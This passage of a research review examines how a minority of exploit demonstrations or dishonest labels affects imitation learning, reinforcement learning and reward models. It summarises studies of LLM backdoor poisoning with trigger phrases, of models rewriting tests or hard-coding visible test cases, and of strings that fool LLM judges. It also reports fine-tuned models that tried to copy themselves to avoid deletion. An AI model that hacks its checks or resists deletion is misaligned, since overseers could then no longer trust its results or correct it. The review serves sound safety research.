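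The loss grew almost in proportion to the malicious share. When the attackers had to stay very close to the honest features, they did less damage even in large numbers. Both findings fit the formula, in which the average shifts by δ times the distance between the two groups. The source is a student conference poster about one toy environment, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect elsewhere.

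Other ways of inferring a reward have a similar weakness. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that methods that look for the most probable reward tend to score frequent behaviour highly, even when it isn't the best. They propose instead that the developer declare how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible score. The algorithm then keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

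Each additional demonstrator can rule out more rewards but can't restore any already ruled out. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, this leaves only the right rewards in the end, even if none of the demonstrators plays well. They also constructed cases in which the maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both remain wrong by a fixed amount, no matter how good the data become.

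The proofs assume that the declared limits are true, which is risky when a demonstrator is an exploiter. A developer who sees glitch users finishing fastest may declare them nearly perfect players. The algorithm would then discard any reward under which glitch users do badly, including the one the developer had in mind.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

If an imitator copies each behaviour in proportion to its share of the data, 50 glitch games among 1,000 should have about ten times the effect of 50 among 10,000. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found cases in which the extra clean data made almost no difference. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed in documents they had made that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

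At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

The pattern was similar in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on examples in which an assistant complied with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack worked. Results were much the same for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

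These results are compatible with copying the mixture, because that rule applies to each situation separately. The trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so they supply all the data on what follows it, however much clean text there is elsewhere. The number of poisoned examples seems to determine whether the model learns to recognise the trigger. At the locked gate, however, every clean game shows a player doing something else, and each one makes the model less likely to choose the wall.

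The fine-tuning experiment kept this second kind of clean data in a fixed ratio, with one harmful request without a trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned example. The researchers varied only the number of harmless requests, which have little bearing on how a model should treat harmful ones. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data offers little protection, but it did not test whether more honest examples of the same situation would help.

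The cave glitch lies between these two cases, because a few honest players also visit the cave. Making the dataset ten times larger would not help if the new games had the same mix of players, since exploiters would still supply 84% of the data from the cave. A developer would need more recordings of honest players there.

The number of glitch games a model would need to see is uncertain. In the NetHack collection, 250 games would be about 0.02% of the total. But using a bug may take a long series of precise moves, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. Their triggers may also fade, as in a separate experiment where further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether behaviours learned at the start of training survive the later stages that turn a raw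 language model into a chatbot.

### Is imitation comparatively safe?

Some researchers regard imitation as one of the safer ways to train a model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives subjective ratings of the risk that a model will exploit flaws in the systems used to train it: "low-medium" for imitation learning and "high" for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model. Imitation only pushes a model to match demonstrations, so the model gains nothing by fooling a scorer. The article describes overfitting, where the model fits the details of its dataset too closely, as the closest equivalent to reward hacking and as fairly harmless.

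The argument is right that behaviour cloning gives a model no reason to search for new exploits. If no recorded player goes through the wall, a policy that tries it only increases its penalty. But if the recordings include the exploit, matching them means copying it, and a model that overfits will copy it more faithfully. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the underlying assumption explicit when it attributes imitation's safety benefits to outputs coming from "safe humans", and a dataset with exploiters doesn't satisfy that assumption.

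With greedy sampling, an imitator can use an exploit more often than the people it copies. The recorded visitors to the cave use the glitch 84% of the time, but a greedy policy trained on their games uses it every time. The chess experiments show that a greedy imitator can also outperform its source, although *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) held that even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source.

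The most detailed defence of imitation concerns human extinction, a much larger danger than exploits. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced model trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it, so a model that did these things would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

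Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments against this view. One, which they attribute to Krueger, is that "achieve this goal" is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so training might produce the simpler rule and therefore a planner more extreme than anyone in the data. They reply that a good predictor has to fit the whole dataset, and a model that acted like a human in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few would be an oddly complicated explanation of data that came only from humans.

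Several of the other arguments describe a goal-seeking process that forms inside the model and takes over its behaviour. In one version, the process imitates people faithfully throughout training and takes over afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply to that version, in part, that training keeps adjusting every part of the model to improve its predictions, so it would gradually remove a hidden goal-seeking process that contributed nothing to those predictions.

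These replies work only for behaviour that is absent from the data. If a few people behave differently in a few contexts, a model that learns the exception gets a lower cross-entropy loss, however complicated the model has to be. Souly and colleagues taught models such an exception with 250 poisoned documents. Even the main argument has a gap, because no dataset shows what people would do if they suddenly had power over everyone else. Some of them might abuse it, and an imitator would have to extrapolate to predict how many.

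Reinforcement learning after imitation weakens the case further, despite the usual penalty for moving away from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that such a penalty can fail to restrain a sufficiently advanced system, even when the imitator learned from a trustworthy policy.

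## When does reinforcement learning amplify a few exploit demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning can make a model use an exploit almost all the time, even when only about 1% of the demonstrations contain it. In other experiments, exploits stay about as common as before or become rarer. The outcome depends largely on how often the model can earn the same reward without the exploit and on how many tasks the exploit works on.

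### What training does to the odds

Developers often train a policy to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the best possible policy under this objective. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward:

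π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two outputs with the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If the reference policy solves a task honestly 30 times as often as it exploits it, and both earn the same reward, the ideal trained policy does too.

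The exploit can still become much more common, because training shifts probability from failed outputs to all rewarded ones, including exploits. If a model exploits a coding task in 1% of attempts and solves it honestly in 30%, exploits make up 1 in 31 rewarded attempts, or about 3%. On a harder task, where both rates are 1%, half of the rewarded attempts are exploits. The table shows the ideal policy's exploit rate on both tasks if exploits and honest solutions earn a reward of 1 and failures earn 0.

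| Penalty strength β | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| 0.2 | 3.2% | 38% |
| Close to 0 | 3.2% | 50% |

Pooling attempts across tasks can exaggerate the change. If the model attempts both tasks equally often, exploits make up 6% of all rewarded attempts before training and 27% afterwards with β close to 0, although the odds on each task don't change. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates the share of exploits for each prompt and then averages those shares.

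The odds stay fixed only when the rewards are equal. At the locked gate, a developer who rewards speed scores going through the wall higher than using the key. If the difference is one point and β is 0.2, the ideal policy goes through the wall in 89% of games, up from 5% at the start.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that real training methods only approximate this ideal. Some developers also leave out the penalty. The formula is still a useful baseline because it shows how much an exploit can spread when training does nothing except favour rewarded outputs.

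### Why checking results keeps the exploits

In the Countdown-Code experiment, a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files so that the test passes. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the demonstrations and kept only those that passed the test, a common practice with model-written examples. Of the 15,599 demonstrations left, about 190 (1.2%) were hacks.

Filtering by outcome can't remove hacks, because a hack passes the test without solving the puzzle. Filtering can also raise their share. If 1% of attempts are hacks, 30% are honest solutions and the rest fail, hacks make up about 3% of the attempts that remain after filtering.

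The effect is strongest on the hard puzzles, where o4-mini tended to cheat. The filter would discard an honest attempt that ended without a solution, because it would fail the test. So although hacks were a tiny minority of the demonstrations overall, they were the only ones that survived on the puzzles o4-mini couldn't solve.

### How 1.2% became 96%

Khalifa and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem. GRPO raises the probability of attempts that score above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of the rest. The models trained on 4,000 new puzzles and were rewarded for passing the test and formatting their answers correctly, with no extra reward for solving the puzzle honestly.

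Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack without any demonstrations. The other six models got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took the models that had not learned to hack, fine-tuned them on o4-mini's demonstrations, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up with hacking rates above 96%. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero.

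A control run shows that the few hacks in the demonstrations caused the later hacking, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. When Khalifa and colleagues removed all of those hacks and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model's hacking rate stayed near zero and it learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles.

The form of the hacks also suggests that the models copied them from the examples. After training on o4-mini's examples, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always hacked by rewriting the test to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without examples, left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The two models differ in size, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the control run.

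The ideal policy would probably not have reached 96%. Qwen2.5-7B almost never hacked after fine-tuning, and the control run showed that it could learn to solve most of the puzzles. If training had preserved the odds of a hack relative to an honest solution, hacks should have stayed rare on puzzles the model could solve. Instead, the model solved fewer puzzles honestly as hacking spread.

### The number of hacks and their share

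Khalifa and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters each on sets of 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three began hacking later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. Llama 3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every share. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B at about 19%, while at the higher shares both reached roughly 45% to 52%.

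The researchers conclude that the share of hacks matters, and contrast this with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a nearly fixed number of poisoned documents was enough. But in sets of a fixed size, a higher share also means more hacks, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 demonstrations, but it reached about 80% when the model was trained on 100 hacks among 2,000. This suggests that the many honest examples in the larger set made the model less likely to hack. The two runs also differed in the total amount of training, which could explain some of the difference.

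Honest demonstrations may also explain the low hacking rate for Qwen2.5-3B. With no demonstrations, it hacked in about 60% of attempts after reinforcement learning, three times its rate when the demonstrations were 5% hacks and 95% honest solutions.

### Transfer and countermeasures

The models that learned to hack these puzzles also cheated more on ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short coding tasks, and showed the models some of the tests. They used another language model to label which of the solutions that passed those tests were cheating. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

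Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-8B's reached 17%. On a harder set of problems from the practice site LeetCode, the rates were 14% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10% for Qwen3-8B. The cheating also took a new form. When asked to write a function that calculates a number from a list, Qwen3-8B wrote one that checked for the two lists in the visible tests, returned the expected answers for them, and returned zero for everything else.

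Several countermeasures tested on Qwen2.5-7B all brought hacking on the puzzles below 20%, but some also damaged honest performance. A strict instruction not to modify the test reduced the share of honest solutions to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to use the loophole, reduced honest solutions early on, though they partly recovered.

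Penalties worked better. The researchers reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more, even though a hack always earned more than an honest failure. They also reduced cheating elsewhere, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the LeetCode problems.

Removing the hacks before fine-tuning gave the best honest performance. This requires reliably checking each demonstration once, whereas a penalty requires checking every attempt during training. Both checks were unusually easy here because the correct answer is simple arithmetic and every hack involves tampering with a file, which is a clearer sign of cheating than most real tasks have.

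### Rare exploits and hard tasks

Training can reinforce only what the model tries, so Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured each exploit's exposure, the average number of times per training step that a model would earn reward with it:

exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts using the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with other language models judging its answers. Some judges often marked an answer as correct when it was only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers took correct answers that the model had written and replaced some of them with 14 exploits of this kind. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

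Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit as having taken hold when its share of the answers rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. At least one exploit took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, which the original model had solved about 17% of the time. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure at the start.

Every exploit that took hold had a starting exposure of at least 1.92. With 256 attempts per step, an exploit has an exposure of 1.92 if the model uses it in 1% of attempts and it fools the judge 75% of the time. In three comparison runs without planted exploits, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.

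Demonstrations of the 14 exploits replaced about a quarter of the examples, far more than a small minority of exploiters would contribute. But the result was the same in six other runs with only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each run, the exploit with the higher exposure took hold first.

No exploit took hold in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the original model had solved 76% of the time. GRPO partly explains this result because it scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem. If an exploit earns the only reward in a group of eight, it gets a score of about +2.5. If six of the other attempts also earn a reward, it gets only about +0.35. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most on problems the model almost never solves.

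A low starting rate may only delay an exploit. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI training company Prime Intellect, describes a model with 1 billion parameters that wrote stories about an ancient forest. Without telling the model, the researchers rewarded it for using a particular word. When the word was "midnight", the share of stories containing it rose from 1.6% to half in 18 training steps. When it was "Tuesday", the share rose from 0.16% to 48% in 100 steps. The experiment used no demonstrations, so it shows how rare behaviour can grow but not how a model inherits it.

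Prime Intellect also found that the model quickly adopted a rewarded word when its official task was very easy. This seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues, but the two exploits earn reward differently. Adding the rewarded word to a good answer raises its score, whereas the exploit in the mathematics experiment replaced the answer and earned no more than a correct one.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems with loopholes in the checks, and found that how often a model hacks at the start only partly explains how soon hacking takes over. A model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of its attempts were hacks. Among runs that started from the same model, hacks took over earlier when the model made more attempts per problem.

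The order of the problems also mattered. Hacks took over relatively early when the problems went from easy to hard. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order makes honest solutions scarce late in training, so they compete less with hacks the model has already found. Four orders they chose with a simulator delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. These hacks came from the models' own attempts, with no demonstrations added.

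### Rewarded mistakes that did not spread

A flawed check doesn't always lead to amplification. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same models on the same 250 programming tasks with each of two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task and was "leaky", meaning it accepted some wrong programs, while the alternative had about 105 per task. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before collecting the data.

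The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests barely changed in the main model (1.5 billion parameters), going from 14.5% to 15.2% over 400 steps. The share was also flat in one of two other model families and fell slightly in the other. On new tasks, the model trained with leaky tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the one trained with strict tests, and the true gap is unlikely to be above 0.75 points.

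Zhang then checked the untrained models. On most of the tasks where leaky tests kept rewarding the same kind of wrong output, that output was already at least as common among the untrained models' passing programs. This is close to what the formula for the ideal policy predicts, because a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one.

Longer runs of 800 steps in two of the families also showed no growth. This is good evidence for one family, but in the other the experiment would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

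These wrong programs looked like honest attempts with mistakes, not exploits in the usual sense, and nobody had added demonstrations of cheating. Only about half of the main model's programs that failed the stricter tests were definitely wrong, because those tests also had faults. The experiment shows that a flawed check can reward the same mistakes for hundreds of steps without making them more common, but it didn't test what happens when a model has learned a deliberate trick.

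### Exploits that work everywhere

Hacking increased sharply in one experiment, but wrong programs didn't spread in the other. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to each exploit's universality, u, which is the share of prompts on which it earns a reward. Rewriting the test works on every Countdown puzzle, so its universality is 1. A wrong program that passes one task's weak tests is usually useless on any other task, so its universality is close to 0.

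How widely an exploit works across prompts matters because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. When an exploit earns a reward on one prompt, the update also makes it more likely on others, and a failure makes it less likely on others too.

A simplified calculation shows which effect wins. Let V be the share of all attempts that pass the check. Where the exploit works, it scores 1 − V above the average. Where it fails, it scores V below the average. If the model tries the exploit equally often on every prompt, the average push is:

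u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

An exploit that works on 30% of prompts therefore becomes more common while the model passes 20% of the time, and less common once the model passes 60% of the time. An exploit that works on every prompt keeps spreading until every attempt passes. Li and colleagues caution that this is only one of several effects of similar size, so it indicates whether an exploit will tend to spread or fade but doesn't predict exactly when it will start to spread.

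The researchers tested the idea on a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from 1 to all 64, while keeping the number of errors in the check constant. They wrote the accepted wrong answers into 3% of the probabilities that the model first learned to copy, rather than using demonstrations from a person or language model.

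The hack fraction is the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over the problems. It was about 13% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it was 2.5% when each wrong answer earned a reward on only one problem and 16% when the same wrong answer earned a reward on all of them. The 16% is an average over ten runs, and one run that reached 56% raised it considerably. The median was 11%, slightly below the starting level.

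The results depended heavily on the training algorithm and the size of its steps. The table shows the change in the hack fraction, in percentage points.

| Training method | Wrong answer works on 1 problem | Wrong answer works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, a common optimiser, with small steps | −10 | +3 |
| Adam with steps three times as large | −10 | +60 |
| GRPO | −10 | +66 |
| Plain gradient descent | about −8 | about +87 |

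With the largest Adam steps the researchers tried, the hack fraction rose even for wrong answers that worked on only one problem. More universal exploits did better at every step size where training stayed stable, but whether a given exploit ended above or below its starting level depended on the step size.

Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model to check that shared parameters were responsible for the link between universality and the hack fraction. The link almost disappeared, and the hack fraction fell by 9 points even when the wrong answer worked on every problem.

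Whether training amplifies an exploit also depends on where the model tends to try it. In another experiment, the model initially gave the same wrong answer about equally often on all the problems. Training in small steps then suppressed that answer even when it earned reward on half of them, because it kept failing on the other half. Demonstrations usually show an exploit where it works, so a model that copies them seldom tries it elsewhere and gets little feedback against it. Demonstrations from exploiters who go straight to the cave with the gold glitch would have this effect.

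For a developer with limited time to fix a check, these results favour fixing the errors that recur across tasks. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that eliminated the same number of cases in which the check accepted a wrong answer. Removing one wrong answer that was accepted on every problem left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing 64 that were each accepted on one problem. With larger training steps, the difference was 38 points.

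A stronger KL penalty protects against amplification but also preserves exploits the model has already learned. In the runs where each wrong answer worked on one problem, a penalty with β = 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its starting level instead of letting it fall. Accuracy was 82% with this penalty and 98% without it.

Li and colleagues present universality as a hypothesis about the larger experiments, because nobody has measured it there. The studies by Khalifa and colleagues and by Zhang also differ in other ways, including model size and whether the models had seen demonstrations of cheating. Zhang's results also don't fully match those of the multiplication model, which mostly suppressed exploits that worked on one problem. Zhang found that wrong programs stayed about as common as before.

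The mathematics experiment by Lyu and colleagues supports the hypothesis. Their model was about the same size as Zhang's, yet exploits spread, so small size alone can't explain Zhang's result. One of their judges accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of problems. That rate is well above the original model's 17% success rate on hard problems and below its 76% on easy ones. Exploits spread against this judge only on the hard problems, as the simplified calculation predicts, although neither group tested it directly.

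### Can harmless exploits lead to worse behaviour?

Demonstrations of exploits can also change a model's other behavior. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,073 short dialogues, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which an assistant games a stated measure of success. For example, if a user says they will grade a text by whether it uses short sentences, the assistant might write a bad text in very short sentences. The dialogues covered 35 kinds of low-stakes task, and the researchers filtered out any that contained lies or dangerous advice.

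The models then exploited measures they hadn't seen before. They also preferred graders likely to overlook poor work. When asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave the highest score. A trained model tried to cheat 94% of the time in a chess game that it could win by tampering with the software.

GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to scores. It sometimes wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, or tried to copy itself to avoid deletion. It generally gave harmful answers less often than models trained on openly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, but it tried to copy itself more often. Training on the coding tasks alone didn't produce this wider misbehaviour, so that seems to require training on many different kinds of exploits.

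These effects persisted when Taylor and colleagues mixed the exploits with many ordinary dialogues, so the result is relevant to datasets where exploiters are a minority. But they used only supervised fine-tuning, on tasks simpler than those that models exploit in practice. They didn't test whether reinforcement learning would strengthen the wider misbehaviour along with the exploits.

### Would human exploiters have the same effect?

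None of these experiments used demonstrations from people who cheated. Khalifa and colleagues used examples written by o4-mini, Taylor and colleagues used examples written by GPT-4o, and Lyu and colleagues inserted fixed strings into a model's own answers. The results can apply to human demonstrations only if the trained model is able to perform the exploit. Rewriting a test takes a few lines of text, which a language model can easily copy, but slipping through a wall in a game may take precise timing.

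Suppose people use a glitch in 1% of games, and a model copying them succeeds with it one time in ten. The model would earn a reward with the glitch in 0.1% of its attempts. With 256 attempts per step, its exposure would be about 0.26, well below the 1.92 at which exploits began to take hold in the mathematics experiment. The Prime Intellect results suggest that such an exploit could still spread if training continued long enough.

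The exploit must also still work during reinforcement learning. People often record their games on public servers, but the model may practise on a version with the bug fixed. Reinforcement learning would then make the exploit rarer, because trying it would waste time and earn no reward.

Recordings of human play may also teach less about why an exploit works, because they usually show only the moves. o4-mini's demonstrations, however, came with a summary of its reasoning. In an attempt with the same format, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it could find no solution, so it would change the test to accept any answer. A model trained on such text might learn the general idea of cheating when stuck, which could help explain why hacking spread to other programming tasks.

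People may also exploit tasks that they could easily do honestly. o4-mini cheated mainly when it was stuck, so honest solutions rarely competed with its hacks on the same puzzles. Speedrunners use glitches even on easy levels, where a model can learn honest play from many other people. If honest play and the glitch earn the same reward, those honest demonstrations should limit how much training amplifies the glitch. But if the reward depends on speed, the glitch has an advantage on every level where it works.

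## How much can a minority of labelers bend a learned preference?

A few percent of dishonest labels make little difference if they are spread evenly across a dataset, but if they are all on one topic, they can reverse the preference the model learns about it. Further training can then make the model act on that reversed preference almost every time.

### Random flips and coordinated votes

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so comparisons can determine only that difference, as Liu and colleagues note. If one answer wins 80% of its comparisons with another, its score ends up ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher.

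Suppose that honest labelers choose the better answer with probability p, and that a share e of all labels, scattered at random, are the opposite of what the labeler really thinks. The better answer then wins this share of the recorded comparisons:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

If p is 80% and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the better answer wins 74% of the time, and its lead shrinks to 1.05 points. In general, randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the margin above 50% by 1 − 2e, so random flips weaken a preference but can't reverse it unless they make up more than half of the labels. Workers who click at random reduce the margin half as much, because half of their clicks are right by chance.

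This supports the contractor who told Cox that deliberately bad ratings probably made little difference.

Labelers who coordinate have more influence when the other labelers are closely divided. If a share e of the labelers always vote for the worse answer and the rest choose the better one with probability p, the better answer wins (1 − e)p of the comparisons. The coordinated group needs more than 37.5% of the votes to overturn an 80% preference, but just over 9% to overturn a 55% preference.

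### Labels concentrated on one topic

If 2% of the labels in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons are dishonest and spread evenly, they would reduce an 80% preference to 78.8%. But if all 2,000 dishonest labels are about one topic that has only 1,000 honest comparisons, they make up two thirds of the data on that topic.

If they always choose the worse answer, the better one wins 800 of the 3,000 comparisons, or 27%, and its lead of 1.39 points becomes a deficit of about 1 point. The reward model's overall accuracy would hardly change. The topic accounts for about 1% of the honest comparisons, so even if accuracy there fell from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points.

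Ordinary users can concentrate their votes this way more easily than paid workers can, because users choose the topic by writing their own prompts. Paid workers usually label whatever the developer sends them.

Some labels also affect the reward model more than others. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that takes a set of dishonestly flipped labels and looks for a smaller set that produces the same reward function. So the percentage of bad labels is a poor measure of the harm they can do.

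Adding a dishonest comparison shifts the balance by one vote, while flipping an honest one shifts it by two because it also removes an honest vote. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that someone who can only add comparisons to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them to mislead the trained model.

### How pooling comparisons can favour a minority

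A minority can also win without lying or concentrating its labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a reward model learns from people who disagree. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity or income.

They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any score to any answer, and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. Borda count, a long-established voting rule, doesn't always choose the answer most people like best.

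Suppose labelers compare three clips of the locked gate. In clip A, the player finds the key. In clip B, the player slips through the wall on the first attempt. In clip C, the player gets through the wall after several failed attempts. Suppose also that 60% of the labelers want honest play and rank the clips A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% enjoy the glitch and rank them B, C, A.

| Clip | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
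|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (wall, first attempt) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (wall, several attempts) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most labelers prefer A to both other clips, but the reward model scores B highest. Every labeler prefers B to C, and those wins make up for B's losses to A.

With more clips like C, a smaller minority can raise B's average above A's. If the minority's share of the labelers is m and there are k clumsy versions of the glitch, A's average is 1 − m and B's is (m + k)/(k + 1). B's average is higher when m is greater than 1/(k + 2). With one such version, the minority has to be larger than a third of the labelers. With eight, just over 10% is enough.

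The outcome therefore depends on which answers the developer asks labelers to compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a matching result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one example, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is best. Raising a third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% changes which answer DPO favours, even with unlimited data.

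Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. From the answers, they estimated how Republicans, Democrats and others would rank the options, then simulated comparisons between the options. A modest change in how often each option appeared in these comparisons changed which one had the highest Borda count.

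Borda count can also work against a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This hurts poorer students much more than it helps everyone else, but a comparison doesn't record how strongly a person feels.

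Disagreement among labelers distorts the ranking when it follows a pattern, such as when one group likes glitches. If hidden differences instead add the same kind of random noise to every answer, the reward model still ranks the answers by their average value to the labelers. Borda count also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Detecting hidden disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so an answer that everybody finds acceptable can get the same score as one that half of the labelers love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead. One version predicts an average and a variance, and the other estimates the probability of each of a set of evenly spaced scores.

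Developers can then measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within each answer)

A low r² means labelers disagree for reasons not captured in the reward model's input. The researchers tested the measure on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. Labelers had chosen the more helpful reply in one half of the data and the less harmful reply in the other. The first version of the method was given no information about these two sets of instructions, but its r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half, and only 0.53 on both together.

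The predicted range can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers gave reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the second version of the distributional method when it judged each reply by the low end of its range. It picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot with either reward model.

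The labelers in this test were honest, so the test shows that the method can detect disagreement but not whether it can detect lying. On the topic with 2,000 dishonest labels and 1,000 honest ones, the method should predict a wide range of scores. A developer would then know to examine that topic, but not which group to believe. If the topic had only 20 honest labels, there would be almost no disagreement for the method to detect.

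### From a small tilt to a consistent behaviour

A reward model that slightly prefers an exploit can produce a policy that uses it nearly all the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, an exploit that wins a share p of its comparisons with honest play has a score advantage of ln(p/(1 − p)). Under a KL penalty of strength β, ideal training therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit by:

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

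The table shows what happens at the locked gate if the reference policy goes through the wall in 5% of games and hunts for the key in the rest.

| Comparisons won by the wall clip | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | 6% | 28% | 74% |
| 60% | 7% | 75% | 99% |

Suppose honest labelers choose the wall clip 45% of the time, and 18% of all labels come from people who always choose it. The wall clip then wins 55% of the comparisons. With β = 0.1, the trained policy uses the wall in 28% of games, compared with 0.7% if all labelers had been honest.

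Strong optimisation also hides the effect of random label flips. With β = 0.1, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons has its odds multiplied by about a million. If flips reduce that to 74%, the factor is still about 35,000, and the policy gives the answer almost every time in either case. Bad labels matter most when they push a preference past 50%.

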